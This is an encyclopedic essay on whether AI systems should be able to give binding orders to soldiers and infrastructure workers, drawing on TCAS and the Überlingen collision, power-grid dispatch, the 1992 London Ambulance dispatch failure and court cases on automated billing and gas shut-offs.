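# Should AI Systems Have Authority to Give Orders to People in Military and Infrastructure Operations?

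## What it means to give an AI authority over people

An AI system has authority over people when it can issue orders that they have to obey. Whether any AI system should have this authority is a question of AI governance and military ethics that arises mainly in military operations and infrastructure. In military operations, software that helps to find targets and plan movements might also tell soldiers where to go and what to do. In infrastructure such as electricity grids, where control centres direct crews in the field, software might take over part of that direction. The question is closely related to the better-known debate about autonomous weapons, but it concerns AI systems that act through people.

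Vestner (2023), in *From Strategy to Orders*, thought it improbable that armed forces would accept AI systems giving instructions to their members. The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, predicted the opposite, because machines are improving faster at the mental work of war than at the physical work. They point to Amazon's warehouses, where machines already tell workers through handheld devices what to collect and where to find it. Software can clearly give people instructions, but whether people should have to follow them is harder to settle, and everyday language is too imprecise to settle it.

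### Orders, advice and authority

An order is an instruction that others expect the recipient to carry out because of who or what issued it, even if the recipient disagrees. For example, a driver turns back when a dispatcher tells her to, although she thinks the road is passable. Advice is a recommendation that the recipient may reject without breaching a duty, as when a navigation app suggests a side road and the driver stays on the motorway. The same words can be advice from one person and an order from another, such as "Stay off the ridge" from a weather forecaster or a sergeant. NATO and the US Army define an order by the relation between the parties. In the definition that Vestner cites, it is a communication that "conveys instructions from a superior to a subordinate".

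The rules for the North American power grid make the same distinction. In a rule printed in the Federal Register (2015), the US energy regulator approved a definition of an "Operating Instruction" as a command, by the personnel who run the grid in real time, to change or preserve the state of some part of it. Discussing possible options does not count. A separate standard, *Transmission Operations*, from NERC, the corporation that writes the grid's reliability rules, requires a power plant operator or local distribution company to comply with each Operating Instruction from its transmission operator, unless compliance is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A company that cannot comply must report this and be able to produce the requirement that prevented it. An instruction can therefore have exceptions and still be an order, since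 the recipient cannot refuse it just because it would have chosen differently.

Command and control are different, though the terms often appear together. Command is the standing authority to give orders to a group of people, together with responsibility for what they do under those orders. A lieutenant, for example, commands a platoon. (In military usage, "a command" can also mean a single order from a commander.) Control is the direct operation of a thing or process, as when an engineer opens a circuit breaker from her console. The NERC standard includes both, since it requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable either through its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions to others. Devitt (2023) argues in *Meaningful Human Command* that a person can command a system, and answer for it, without constant direct control over it. Similarly, a colonel commands soldiers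 without directing their every movement.

Authority has more than one source. De jure authority is a right to give orders that is given by law or an organisation's rules, such as a police officer's right to close a road. De facto authority is the power to get people to follow instructions, with or without a formal right, as when a crew still obeys a retired foreman. Delegated authority is authority that a person or body grants to another within stated limits and can withdraw. For example, grid companies must give their system operators (the control-room staff who run the network) authority to approve planned outages of monitoring and control equipment.

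Authority does not depend on whether people trust the source of an order. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, tie authority to decision rights and expectations of compliance. They distinguish it from trust (what people expect of a system's competence), reliance (how they use its output) and legitimacy (whether they consider the arrangement proper). Employees may have to follow a system they distrust. They may also think its advice is excellent but deny that it has any right to decide for them.

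In their example, an AI recommends how to divide work among staff. In one version, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations become default assignments, and an employee who wants to depart from one must justify it. The software is identical in both, but it has more influence in the second because the organisation has shifted the burden of justification to the person who disagrees.

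Advice is a de facto order if people follow it as they would an order because refusing has bad consequences, takes time or is unusual. Vestner describes how military staff could come to treat an AI system's recommendations this way without anyone deciding that they should. Recommendations come faster and grow more complex, and staff stop questioning them, lack the time to assess them, or cannot work out how the system reached them. If staff act on the recommendations anyway, the system is in effect issuing orders. Vestner adds that soldiers at lower levels who receive instructions over a network may be unable to tell whether a person or an AI system produced them, and suggests that doctrine would have to make the process transparent. This is a prediction about behaviour rather than a measurement of it, but it is enough to show that an armed force could formally ban orders from AI systems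 and still have staff who follow AI recommendations as orders.

### The chain of command and four arrangements

In an armed force, orders pass down a chain of command, a line of superiors along which others can trace responsibility back up. NDU Press (2017), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, describes it as a web of appointed commanders from the President to the lowest private. The chain exists partly because one person can direct only so many others, so a superior divides the force among subordinate commanders and grants each of them authority. The US Defense Department, as quoted in Fandom's *Command and control*, likewise defines command and control in terms of authority exercised by "a properly designated commander".

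An AI system could enter this chain in several ways, and much confusion comes from treating them as one. In rising order of machine authority, there are four:

1. In the advisory arrangement, the AI recommends and a person decides and gives the order. A planning tool proposes routes, and a captain picks one and orders the company to take it.
2. In the approval arrangement, the AI drafts or relays orders, and a person must approve each one before it goes out. The tool writes the movement order and the captain signs it.
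3. In the bounded arrangement, the AI issues orders itself, within limits that a person has set beforehand. The captain authorises the system to move the company's vehicles inside one valley until dawn, and the drivers take their instructions from it.
4. In the unbounded arrangement, the AI issues orders on its own judgement, with no prior limit on what they may concern. The same system could send the drivers anywhere, for any purpose, or tell them to abandon the vehicles and fight.

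The dispute over AI command is about the bounded and unbounded arrangements. Under the advisory and approval arrangements, a person still gives the order, at least formally, and most objections to machine authority do not apply. These two arrangements become part of the dispute when the person's role has become a formality and the AI's advice or draft is in effect an order.

The debate on autonomous weapons distinguishes two roles for a person. A human in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it, while a human on the loop can intervene to stop a system that otherwise acts on its own. The US counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, a radar- and computer-controlled gun that entered service in 2010, can engage targets without human supervision. Sparrow and Henschke report that US doctrine nevertheless puts a person in the loop to authorise engagements, to reduce the risk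 of hitting friendly forces. They also suspect that this person is unlikely to contradict the machine, so someone whom doctrine places in the loop may contribute very little.

When an AI gives orders, the approval arrangement has a human in the loop, while the bounded arrangement may have a human on the loop or none. These terms do not cover the recipient of the order. A soldier who receives an order from a machine is not in the loop in the usual sense, because nobody has asked for his approval, but he may still be the last person able to stop a mistake. To stop a bad order, a supervisor on the loop has to notice it, decide that it is bad and reach the recipient before he carries it out. If the order is quick to carry out, there may be no time to do this.

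The bounded arrangement depends on its limits. Armed forces already set limits in advance through rules of engagement, which authorise or restrict the use of force, the positioning of troops and the use of particular capabilities. Vestner suggests that such rules could confine an AI system to a geographical zone or a list of tasks, set time checks, and require the system to flag unexpected events. They could also require its operators to refer certain matters up the chain of command. Vestner is mainly concerned with what the system itself may do, but the same kinds of rules could restrict what it may order people to do, for instance by letting it order them to move but never to fire.

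Devitt develops a related idea for machines that act too fast or too slowly for people to follow. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. A commander would study the system at length in simulation, slowed down or sped up to a human pace, then authorise a set of future actions and remain responsible for them. Devitt acknowledges much evidence suggesting that medical directives make little difference to the outcomes that matter, because clinical conditions change quickly and real cases go beyond what the plan covered. Devitt replies that an autonomous system, unlike a patient, can be restricted to functions that people can plan for.

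That reply seems weaker once the system gives orders to people. A commander can restrict the kinds of order a system may issue, but not the circumstances in which soldiers receive them. Almost any restriction would allow an order to move fifty metres east, which can be harmless or fatal depending on what is there.

Even the more speculative proposals rarely give an AI truly unbounded authority. Sparrow and Henschke imagine an AI in the place of a general, but they presume that civilian leaders would set its war objectives. The AI would have very wide discretion over what to demand of people in pursuing those objectives, so it falls between the bounded and unbounded arrangements.

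Two mythological creatures have become shorthand for who leads a team of people and machines. Paul Scharre coined "centaur warfighting" for teams in which people direct machines, after the creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke responded with the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body, for teams in which machines direct people. The label depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. A squad led by an AI is a minotaur, but if the team also includes the human officer who commands that AI, it is more like a centaur.

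### Firing a weapon and ordering a soldier to fire

AI command is a separate issue from autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system, in a passage Devitt quotes, as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition doesn't involve giving anyone instructions. An automatic gun that shoots down a mortar shell uses force without exercising authority over anyone.

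Suppose instead that a system orders a gunner to fire on a vehicle. The gunner now stands between the system's output and the harm, and he can hold fire if he sees a child beside the vehicle whom the sensors missed. How much protection this gives depends on whether the rules let him refuse and whether he would do so in practice. He is also expected to obey the order, which may put his life at risk and may make him party to a killing he would not have chosen. Who is legally responsible for that killing is a separate question. Many orders, such as one sending soldiers to unload trucks under shellfire, do not involve using a weapon, so they raise the question of authority without raising that of autonomous weapons.

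Sparrow and Henschke nevertheless think that the two questions are linked. They write that if it is wrong to let machines tell people what to do, it is difficult to see how letting machines kill people could be permissible. This argument has some force, since being killed is worse than being told to move. But some objections to machine orders do not apply to autonomous weapons. Someone might object to a person having to set aside his own judgement in favour of a machine's, which the victim of an autonomous weapon is not asked to do. Opposing autonomous weapons also does not require opposing machine orders. One can oppose the weapons because no person decides each attack, and still accept machine orders provided that the soldier who receives them may refuse.

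### The platoon and the switch

Two invented cases help to keep the discussion concrete.

In the platoon case, a system directing several units in a town orders a platoon to leave a building within 60 seconds and cross open ground. The soldiers can see that the open ground is dangerous, but they see nothing wrong with the building. The system may have used drones, satellites and intercepted signals to detect artillery that is about to hit the building, or it may have misread its data. The platoon has no way to check, and any explanation long enough to be convincing could use up the 60 seconds. The soldiers may be killed if they stay and the system is right, or if they leave and it is wrong.

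The background to the switch case is the US procedure for line crews, which OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool* sets out for employers. The worker in charge of a crew asks the system operator to cut power to a line. The system operator has the line isolated and tagged, and the crew tests that it is dead and attaches protective grounds, which connect it to earth. The crew's permission to work on the dead line is called its clearance. To hand the line back, the worker in charge must tell everyone that the clearance is about to end, make sure that they are clear of the equipment and will stay clear, and have the grounds removed. Under the federal rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, only the employee who requested the clearance may release it, unless the employer has transferred that responsibility. The rule also bars anyone from starting to re-energise a line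 until all crews have released their clearances and all employees are clear.

A grid control system in the system operator's place might order a line worker to close a switch that would make a line live, because its records show the line as clear. The worker believes that a colleague is still working on the line. The records may be wrong because someone released the clearance too early or entered it against the wrong line, or the colleague may have left ten minutes ago without the worker noticing.

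In the platoon case, the system may have vital information that the people on the spot lack, whereas in the switch case the person on the spot may have it. The line worker can also leave the switch open and call for a check, which usually means a longer power cut. The platoon has no such safe option, because staying in the building could be dangerous if the system is right.

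## Control systems that already instruct pilots, power plant operators and ambulance crews

Pilots, power plant operators and ambulance crews have all worked under instructions that a machine composed, and in each case the organisation in charge expected them to comply. The machines followed fixed rules or solved a well-defined calculation, and were not AI in the present sense. But they have been in service for years, and official investigators have examined their worst failures in detail, so they are probably the best available evidence of what happens when an organisation gives a machine some authority over people.

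### How TCAS tells a pilot to climb

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose instructions to pilots can override an air traffic controller's. It is a last resort for when controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart, and it works independently of equipment on the ground.

TCAS sends out radio signals, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. The replies give the computer each aircraft's distance and bearing, and its altitude if the transponder reports it. The computer works out the closing speed from several replies in a row, then divides the distance by that speed to get the time left until the two aircraft are closest. For an aircraft 5 nautical miles away and closing at 600 knots, this is 5/600 of an hour, or 30 seconds. At 150 knots, it would be two minutes. TCAS also applies a minimum distance, because an aircraft closing slowly could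 get dangerously near while the calculated time was still long. It runs a similar test on altitude and treats the other aircraft as a threat only if both tests show a conflict.

The crew first hear a traffic advisory, a voice calling "traffic, traffic". According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, this comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, and the pilots should look for the other aircraft but must not manoeuvre. If the aircraft keep converging, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach and instructs the pilots, typically to climb or descend. Both advisories come earlier at higher altitudes, so the aircraft 30 seconds away would trigger a resolution advisory at cruising height. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

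The pilots then have to carry out the instruction. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German air accident bureau's account of a collision two years earlier, the pilot flying switches off the autopilot and starts to climb or descend within five seconds, while the other pilot monitors. If the first manoeuvre isn't enough, TCAS can raise the required rate of climb or descent from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute. It announces "clear of conflict" once the danger has passed.

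Despite its name, a resolution advisory is an order in the sense used here. The BFU held that crews must comply without delay, because checking with the controller first could use up the time left to avoid a collision. It criticised a German regulation for using the word "recommendation", which suggested that pilots had a choice.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo aircraft with a crew of two were approaching each other at right angles, at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated on quiet nights for years. Technicians were working on the system, and he did not know that its visual warning of converging aircraft was unavailable. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger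 about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone him, but could not get through.

The following sequence comes from BFU, which reconstructed it from the flight recorders and radio recordings.

| Seconds after the traffic advisory | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" |
| 7 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
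| 14 | TCAS instructs the crew to climb as they begin to descend | TCAS instructs the crew to descend, and they comply |
| 21 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 28 | | TCAS instructs the crew to descend faster |
| 37 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 42 | TCAS instructs the crew to climb faster | |
| 50 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

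All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. BFU could not establish why he chose to follow the controller. He may have had high expectations of air traffic control, or doubted that TCAS entitled him to depart from the controller's instructions. He may also not have known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite advisory. BFU assumed that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

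Either source of instructions could have prevented the collision on its own. The controller spoke too late to preserve the required separation, but BFU concluded that his instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not sent the Boeing down as well. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. They collided because the controller and TCAS each gave instructions without information about the other's. TCAS could not take the controller's instructions into account, and the controller could learn of a resolution advisory only if a crew reported it by radio, since there was no automatic link to the ground.

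The Boeing's crew did what the procedures required, but following the instruction to descend faster reduced the height difference between the aircraft. If an instruction depends on two people moving in opposite directions, it can be more dangerous for one of them to obey than for neither to.

TCAS could already reverse an instruction, telling a descending crew to climb instead, but only under strict conditions. At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first resolution advisory, and at least four had to remain before the predicted collision. The aircraft also had to be more than 100 feet apart already in the new direction, and the predicted gap had to be wider with the reversal than with the original instruction. These conditions were not met that night. The designers had restricted reversals because frequent changes of direction would have made pilots trust the system less. A later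 revision, which the FAA describes in its booklet on TCAS version 7.1, improved the reversal logic for cases where one aircraft chases the other vertically.

The rules in force in 2002 did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when their instructions conflicted. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had published procedures that left pilots free to use their best judgement. The Tupolev's operations manual gave controllers the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that controllers had priority. BFU listed this confusion among the causes of the accident.

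Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever the controller had told them. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, a guide from the airlines' trade association and Europe's air traffic management organisation, explains the rule that followed. Pilots must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, notify the controller, and return to their last assigned level once the conflict is over. ICAO's procedures already barred controllers from interfering with the flight path of a crew that had reported an advisory. The machine's instruction therefore overrides the controller's, but only for one manoeuvre, which in a case like Überlingen lasts well under a minute.

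### When pilots may refuse, and how often they comply

Pilots do not have to follow every TCAS instruction. BFU proposed in 2004 that they should respond at once "unless doing so would jeopardize the safety of the airplane". Warnings of a stall, a collision with the ground or wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) take priority over TCAS. TCAS also withholds some instructions in cases that include flight at low level, as EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2021) describes. But a pilot who has a good reason not to climb when told to still may not descend. BFU wanted an absolute ban on manoeuvring in the opposite direction, because the other aircraft's crew is probably relying on the pilot not to do so.

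The Boeing's training manual had a wider exception. It let crews depart from an advisory if they could see the other aircraft and were certain of a safer course. The Überlingen collision showed how unreliable sight can be. The Tupolev's crew had spotted the Boeing well before the collision, and their navigator thought it would pass beneath them. At night, with the aircraft closing at about 710 knots, neither crew could have judged the other's relative height until the last few seconds. Pilots can refuse an advisory, but FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation says that a crew that does not respond to one "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

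Crews often do not follow resolution advisories, even though the rule is urgent and clear. In *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski assessed radar data covering nine million flight hours and classified only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, the crew either did not follow the instruction or flew the opposite way. Twelve seconds after the advisory, the share flown correctly was much higher, but almost a third were still flown incorrectly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international pilots' and controllers' associations, IFALPA and IFATCA, puts the share of crews who manoeuvred in the opposite direction at 34%. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) also found aircraft flying every day in core European airspace with TCAS out of service or in a mode that gives only traffic advisories.

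According to its summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, the study did not examine why crews failed to comply. Lack of training may be one reason. In *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5% of pilots involved in events where crews did not follow an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. The wording of advisories has also caused problems. In *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, Learmount describes an Airbus pilot who heard "adjust vertical speed" while climbing and climbed much faster, nearly causing a collision. Version 7.1 of TCAS replaced that phrase with "level off".

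EUROCONTROL's *The European Experience in the Implementation of ACAS II* reports a significant safety benefit from carrying TCAS widely and operating it correctly, so these figures don't show that the system fails. Many advisories presumably come when the aircraft would have missed each other anyway, so a wrong response often does no harm. FlightGlobal reports that EUROCONTROL found cases in which vertical separation shrank significantly without a correct response, but too few for statistically significant conclusions about safety. The data do show that giving a system a formal right to be obeyed does not make people obey it reliably, even with training and the memory of 71 deaths. This is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

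### How software dispatches power plants

Electricity grid operators send machine-composed instructions far more routinely. Supply has to match demand at every moment. In much of North America, plant owners submit offers stating how much power they can supply and at what price. The grid operator's software uses these offers, a demand forecast and the limits of the network to calculate the cheapest mix of plant output that meets demand without overloading any line. It repeats this about every five minutes and sends each plant a new output target. Faster automatic signals correct small imbalances in between.

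Suppose that customers need 150 megawatts (MW). Plant A offers up to 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and plant B offers up to 100 MW at $50. If *a* and *b* are the two outputs in MW, the software minimizes the hourly cost, 20*a* + 50*b*, while keeping *a* + *b* = 150 and neither output above 100. It therefore takes 100 MW from plant A and 50 MW from plant B. If the line from plant A can carry only 80 MW, the software adds the condition that *a* cannot exceed 80, and plant B supplies the other 70 MW.

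| | Plant A | Plant B | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No line limit | 100 MW | 50 MW | $2,000 + $2,500 = $4,500 |
| Line from A limited to 80 MW | 80 MW | 70 MW | $1,600 + $3,500 = $5,100 |

The limit costs $600 an hour, because 20 MW now comes from a plant that charges $30 more per megawatt-hour. Plant A's staff may see no reason for the reduction, since their plant is running well, it is the cheaper of the two, and the limit is elsewhere on the network. As in the platoon case, the system giving the instruction has information that the recipients lack.

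If the whole market paid $50, plant A would also give up profit by obeying, since it could sell its other 20 MW at that price. Many markets avoid this by setting a separate price at each location. Once the line is full, an extra megawatt-hour at plant A is worth only $20, so the plant gains nothing by exceeding its target. Grid operators can use these prices to make it profitable for plants to follow instructions, or at least to keep them from losing money by doing so. Military commanders have no equivalent price to offer soldiers ordered to cross open ground under fire.

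The result depends on accurate data. If the line can carry 100 MW but the software has a limit of 80, customers pay $600 an hour more than necessary. If the line can carry only 80 MW but the software has a limit of 100, the software sends 20 MW too much down the line and may damage it. Control-room staff monitor the actual flows and can intervene, and the next calculation can use corrected data.

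Under the NERC rules, only the personnel who run the grid can issue an Operating Instruction, so a target that software sends by itself does not qualify, although market rules and contracts may penalise a plant that ignores it. If a member of the control-room staff tells a plant to cut its output to 80 MW, the plant must comply unless an exception applies. The standard has exceptions for safety and equipment, so a risk of damage to the turbine could be a valid reason to refuse, but a preference for selling more power could not.

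Dispatch software therefore works in the bounded arrangement, with people on the loop. By law, only a person at an identifiable company can give the strongest form of command. Nobody has to use that power in routine operation, because the software's targets usually match what the staff want.

### London's ambulances in October 1992

In 1992 the London Ambulance Service covered about 600 square miles and received between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes the paper dispatch system that managers tried to replace. Staff wrote the details of each call on a form, a conveyor belt carried it across the control room, and a human allocator chose an ambulance. Stations and crews also had some say in which vehicle went.

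The new system's software tracked ambulances by radio and recorded their status when crews pressed buttons on a terminal in the cab, for instance on arriving at an incident. It used this information to propose the most suitable vehicle and could send the instruction straight to the crew. The designers intended human allocators to handle only the most complex cases. The inquiry team thought that regular attempts to "question or second guess the system" would impair its performance. The plan therefore required staff to trust the system completely, and the team noted that it would have to work perfectly all the time to earn that trust.

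For months staff had used the software with paper copies as a backup and overridden its suggestions when necessary. At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers removed the paper backup, rearranged the control room and allowed only the allocations the software proposed. Some call-takers could now send an ambulance themselves if the nearest one was less than 11 minutes away. That morning the service had 81 unresolved problem reports on the system, including two for faults that its own classification rated as severe and requiring a fix before the system was used.

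Early in the morning, calls were few enough for staff to cope. As calls increased, the software lost track of more vehicles because of radio blind spots, transmission faults and buttons that crews had not pressed. It sent several ambulances to the same incident, or a distant one when a closer one was free. Because fewer vehicles appeared to be available, the software had to search over longer distances, which needed more computing and took longer. Each inconsistency also generated an error message, and unresolved messages generated more, which slowed the system further and pushed unread messages off the top of the screen. At one point staff cleared the message queue to speed up the system, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance.

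Meanwhile, waiting callers rang again to ask where their ambulance was. Average ringing times peaked at about ten minutes. The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* describes calls that disappeared and ambulances that took several hours to arrive. In Hansard (1992), the record of parliamentary debates, the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, blamed "exceptional circumstances". But the inquiry team found that the service had carried fewer patients than the October average on both days. After correcting for repeat calls, call volume was only 6% above normal.

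Crews responded in ways that the software could not handle. Some took a different vehicle from the one it had assigned, and sometimes a different crew went. Some stopped pressing the status buttons because messages kept failing to transmit, and a few were suspected of pressing them wrongly on purpose. Managers repeatedly blamed sabotage, but the inquiry team found no direct evidence of it and concluded that any deliberate misuse would have been only one of many causes.

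Crews also had reasons to resent the system, which sent them further and further from their home stations into unfamiliar districts and gave them text on a screen instead of conversations with the control room. Managers had hoped that impartial software would end the old practice of letting stations choose which vehicle to send. The inquiry team called them "misguided or naive" for believing that a computer system could by itself change how people worked. When a crew used its own judgement about which vehicle to send, the software still recorded the assigned vehicle as having gone. This error led to bad allocations, which frustrated crews further and made them less likely to follow the system's instructions.

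The inquiry team concluded that the computer system had worked as designed on those two days, but that the design was flawed. On the afternoon of 27 October the service went back to a partly manual method, with stations again choosing vehicles. This worked reasonably well until the software crashed on 4 November. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time the system sent out a vehicle, and after about three weeks there was none left. The backup did not take over, because nobody had tested it with the printers the service was using.

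Press reports linked the delays to patients' deaths, but no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused one. In Hansard (1993), Bottomley reported that the inquiry had found failures on all sides, and the chairman of the ambulance board resigned. The inquiry team recommended introducing computer dispatch in stages, with allocation by call-takers among the last. The London Ambulance Service later returned to computer dispatch, and its *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes multi-layered contingency plans for IT failures and major incidents.

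### What made narrow authority work

TCAS and power dispatch succeeded only partly because their tasks were narrow. Choosing the nearest free ambulance is a fairly narrow task too, but the London software depended on hundreds of people reporting their own status correctly, and its data became less accurate when they did not. TCAS measures the other aircraft's position whether or not anyone obeys it, and a grid operator can meter what a plant actually produces. Machine authority seems to need a task with few possible outputs and with inputs the machine can check.

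The logic also has to be tested, along with the people and backups around it. TCAS went through several versions, and its calculations and wording were changed after experience with real encounters. These changes did not help much at Überlingen, where the Tupolev's crew had taken a course on TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator. The Boeing's crew had trained in a simulator, but not with an advisory that conflicted with a controller's instruction. London's ambulance service skipped most of this testing and first ran its dispatch system under a full load during real emergencies.

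Pilots and plant operators can refuse an instruction for a short list of accepted reasons, and they must report the refusal so others can adjust. In London, the full computer system had no good way to accommodate an ambulance crew that sensibly sent a different vehicle. People made exceptions anyway, without recording them in the software. If an authority recognises no legitimate refusals, people will probably still refuse, and the authority will have less information about those refusals.

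The successful systems had institutions behind them that could be held to account and could correct mistakes. After Überlingen, investigators reconstructed the sequence to the second, identified the contradictory rules and got them changed. London's ambulance service also had formal accountability, through a board, executives and a supervising health authority. But according to South West Thames Regional Health Authority, the board neither received nor sought enough information to exercise its responsibilities. The board accepted assurances that managers were fixing the problems and never commissioned a full independent review.

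The switch case comes fairly close to meeting these conditions for a general AI system, one that can direct many kinds of activity. A grid control system could issue switching orders from a limited menu, and the line worker's belief that a colleague is still on the line is the sort of safety reason that existing rules accept. Leaving the switch open is usually safe, so an exception does little harm even if the worker is mistaken. The main weakness is the record of who is on the line. If it depends on people reporting their own status, the system could make the same kind of error as London's.

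The platoon case is much harder. The exception "unless it is unsafe" works for pilots because climbing is normally safe. For the soldiers, both staying and leaving may be deadly, so the same exception would excuse either almost every refusal or none. Engineers can test TCAS against huge numbers of simulated encounters because a few quantities, mainly distance, height and speed, describe each one. A town full of soldiers and civilians can't be described so briefly, and the enemy has good reason to make any description misleading. BFU could also defend obeying TCAS by arguing that the pilot had no better basis for a decision. That may be true of the platoon, but nobody can establish it in advance for every order a general system might give.

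A more general system might avoid some of the old failures. It could have detected that the Tupolev was descending and reversed its instruction to the Boeing, or inferred that an ambulance crew had forgotten to press a button. But pilots can respond within five seconds partly because they already know the few instructions TCAS may give. The limits on reversals gave up some flexibility to protect pilots' trust in those instructions.

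An organisation could try to get both by letting a general AI choose only from a short list of permitted orders. The record of TCAS would support using the list but would be little evidence of the AI's judgement in choosing from it, so the organisation would have to test that separately. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model, since in London one careless code change crashed the whole system three weeks later.

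## Automated bills, debt notices and accusations

Billing software is a precedent for AI command because a gas bill is in some ways like an order. The company expects the customer to pay whether or not she agrees with the amount, and it can cut off her gas if she refuses. Since the 1960s, companies and governments have let computers produce such demands in bulk, and some later relied on computer output to accuse people of fraud and theft.

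A bill only asserts that a duty already exists, whereas an order can create one. The driver, for example, had no reason to turn back until she received the dispatcher's order. If the customer owes nothing, the bill has no legal force, however official it looks. A wrong bill is therefore at most a de facto order, which people obey because the consequences of refusing are too severe.

Billing systems also direct the company's own staff. When the software lists a house for disconnection, an employee has to drive there and turn off the gas. Much like the line worker in the switch case, he carries out a machine's instruction that affects somebody else, and he may be the last person able to notice a mistake.

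### Repossessions and gas shut-offs in the United States

Several early cases involved Ford Motor Credit, which financed car purchases. *Computer Transactions* (Chandler, 1977) describes how the company's computer wrongly reported that a customer in Georgia named Hitchcock was behind on her payments. When an agent came to take the car, she showed him two money order receipts and a copy of a cashier's check. He told his superiors, who ordered him to take it anyway. The accounting department had apparently never entered her payments in the computerised ledger. In 1967 the Georgia Court of Appeals upheld a jury's award of exemplary damages, which punish the defendant as well as compensate the victim.

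The agent on the doorstep was right to look at the evidence and report it, but he had no power to act on it. His superiors had that power, but they trusted the printout over his report.

Kentucky's highest court upheld punitive damages against the same company two years later, in *Ford Motor Credit Co. v. Swarens*. It wrote that "trust in the infallibility of a computer is hardly a defense" when the company had repeated and obvious chances to avoid the error. A company therefore had to check a computer's output once someone gave it reason to doubt the result. In 1975 a federal court in New Jersey applied similar reasoning to the government. It observed that a computer "can also make errors at high speed", so anyone who keeps records on a computer must have suitable controls.

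Courts did not punish every malfunction. Chandler also describes a bank that missed the deadline for returning two checks because its new computer had broken down. A federal appeals court excused the delay because the bank had responded to the breakdown diligently, working to repair the machine and to process the checks by other means.

The largest of the early cases began in Toledo, Ohio, where Columbia Gas served about 140,000 customers. The facts come from *Palmer v. Columbia Gas Company of Ohio* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, 1972) and the Sixth Circuit's decision on appeal, *Palmer v. Columbia Gas of Ohio, Inc* (1973). A computer in Columbus, about 140 miles away, produced all the bills and shut-off notices. Meter readers came every other month at most, and when the computer had no reading, it estimated the customer's use. It usually estimated too low, so the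 first bill after a reading could be very large. One woman received about five estimated bills of around $12 each and then a bill for more than $197.

One gas customer arranged to pay in instalments. The company's computer kept sending her a shut-off notice every month, and the company sent another notice asking her to disregard it. She paid each instalment, but the company cut off her gas in mid-December. Another customer, who had seven children, lost his gas in January although he had mailed his payment five days earlier. When he called, an employee told him, "Tough. Pay the bill again." The temperature in his house fell to 45 degrees Fahrenheit.

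The company issued between 120,000 and 140,000 shut-off notices a year in the Toledo area but carried out only about 6,000 shut-offs. About 95% of the notices did not lead to a shut-off, and customers had little way of telling which ones were serious. The employees who turned off the gas, called collectors, could grant extra time to pay, but the company gave them no reason to do so. They did not have to speak to anyone before turning off the gas and usually did not, even to confirm that they had the right address.

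The trial judge found that the company had "relied uncritically upon its computer" and on fallible clerks. He ordered it to put people back into the process, and the order set out what they had to do:

- A collector had to speak to the customer or another responsible adult in the household before turning off the gas. If nobody was available, the company had to send a certified letter.
- If the customer said that she had paid or disputed the bill, the collector had to wait at least 24 hours.
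- If she contacted the company in that time, someone at the level of office manager or above had to investigate the facts and explain the company's position to her directly.
- If a series of low estimates had caused the debt, the company could not cut her off for it and had to spread it over monthly instalments.

The company could still cut off gas without notice in an emergency that threatened health or safety. The judge accepted that the old procedure was quick and effective, but quoted an earlier Supreme Court opinion that the Constitution "recognizes higher values than speed and efficiency".

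The Sixth Circuit agreed that the shut-offs violated customers' right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Chandler reads the decision as entitling customers to at least human intervention. Wein (1992), in *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts*, goes a little further and reads it as requiring people who could respond more flexibly than the computer system.

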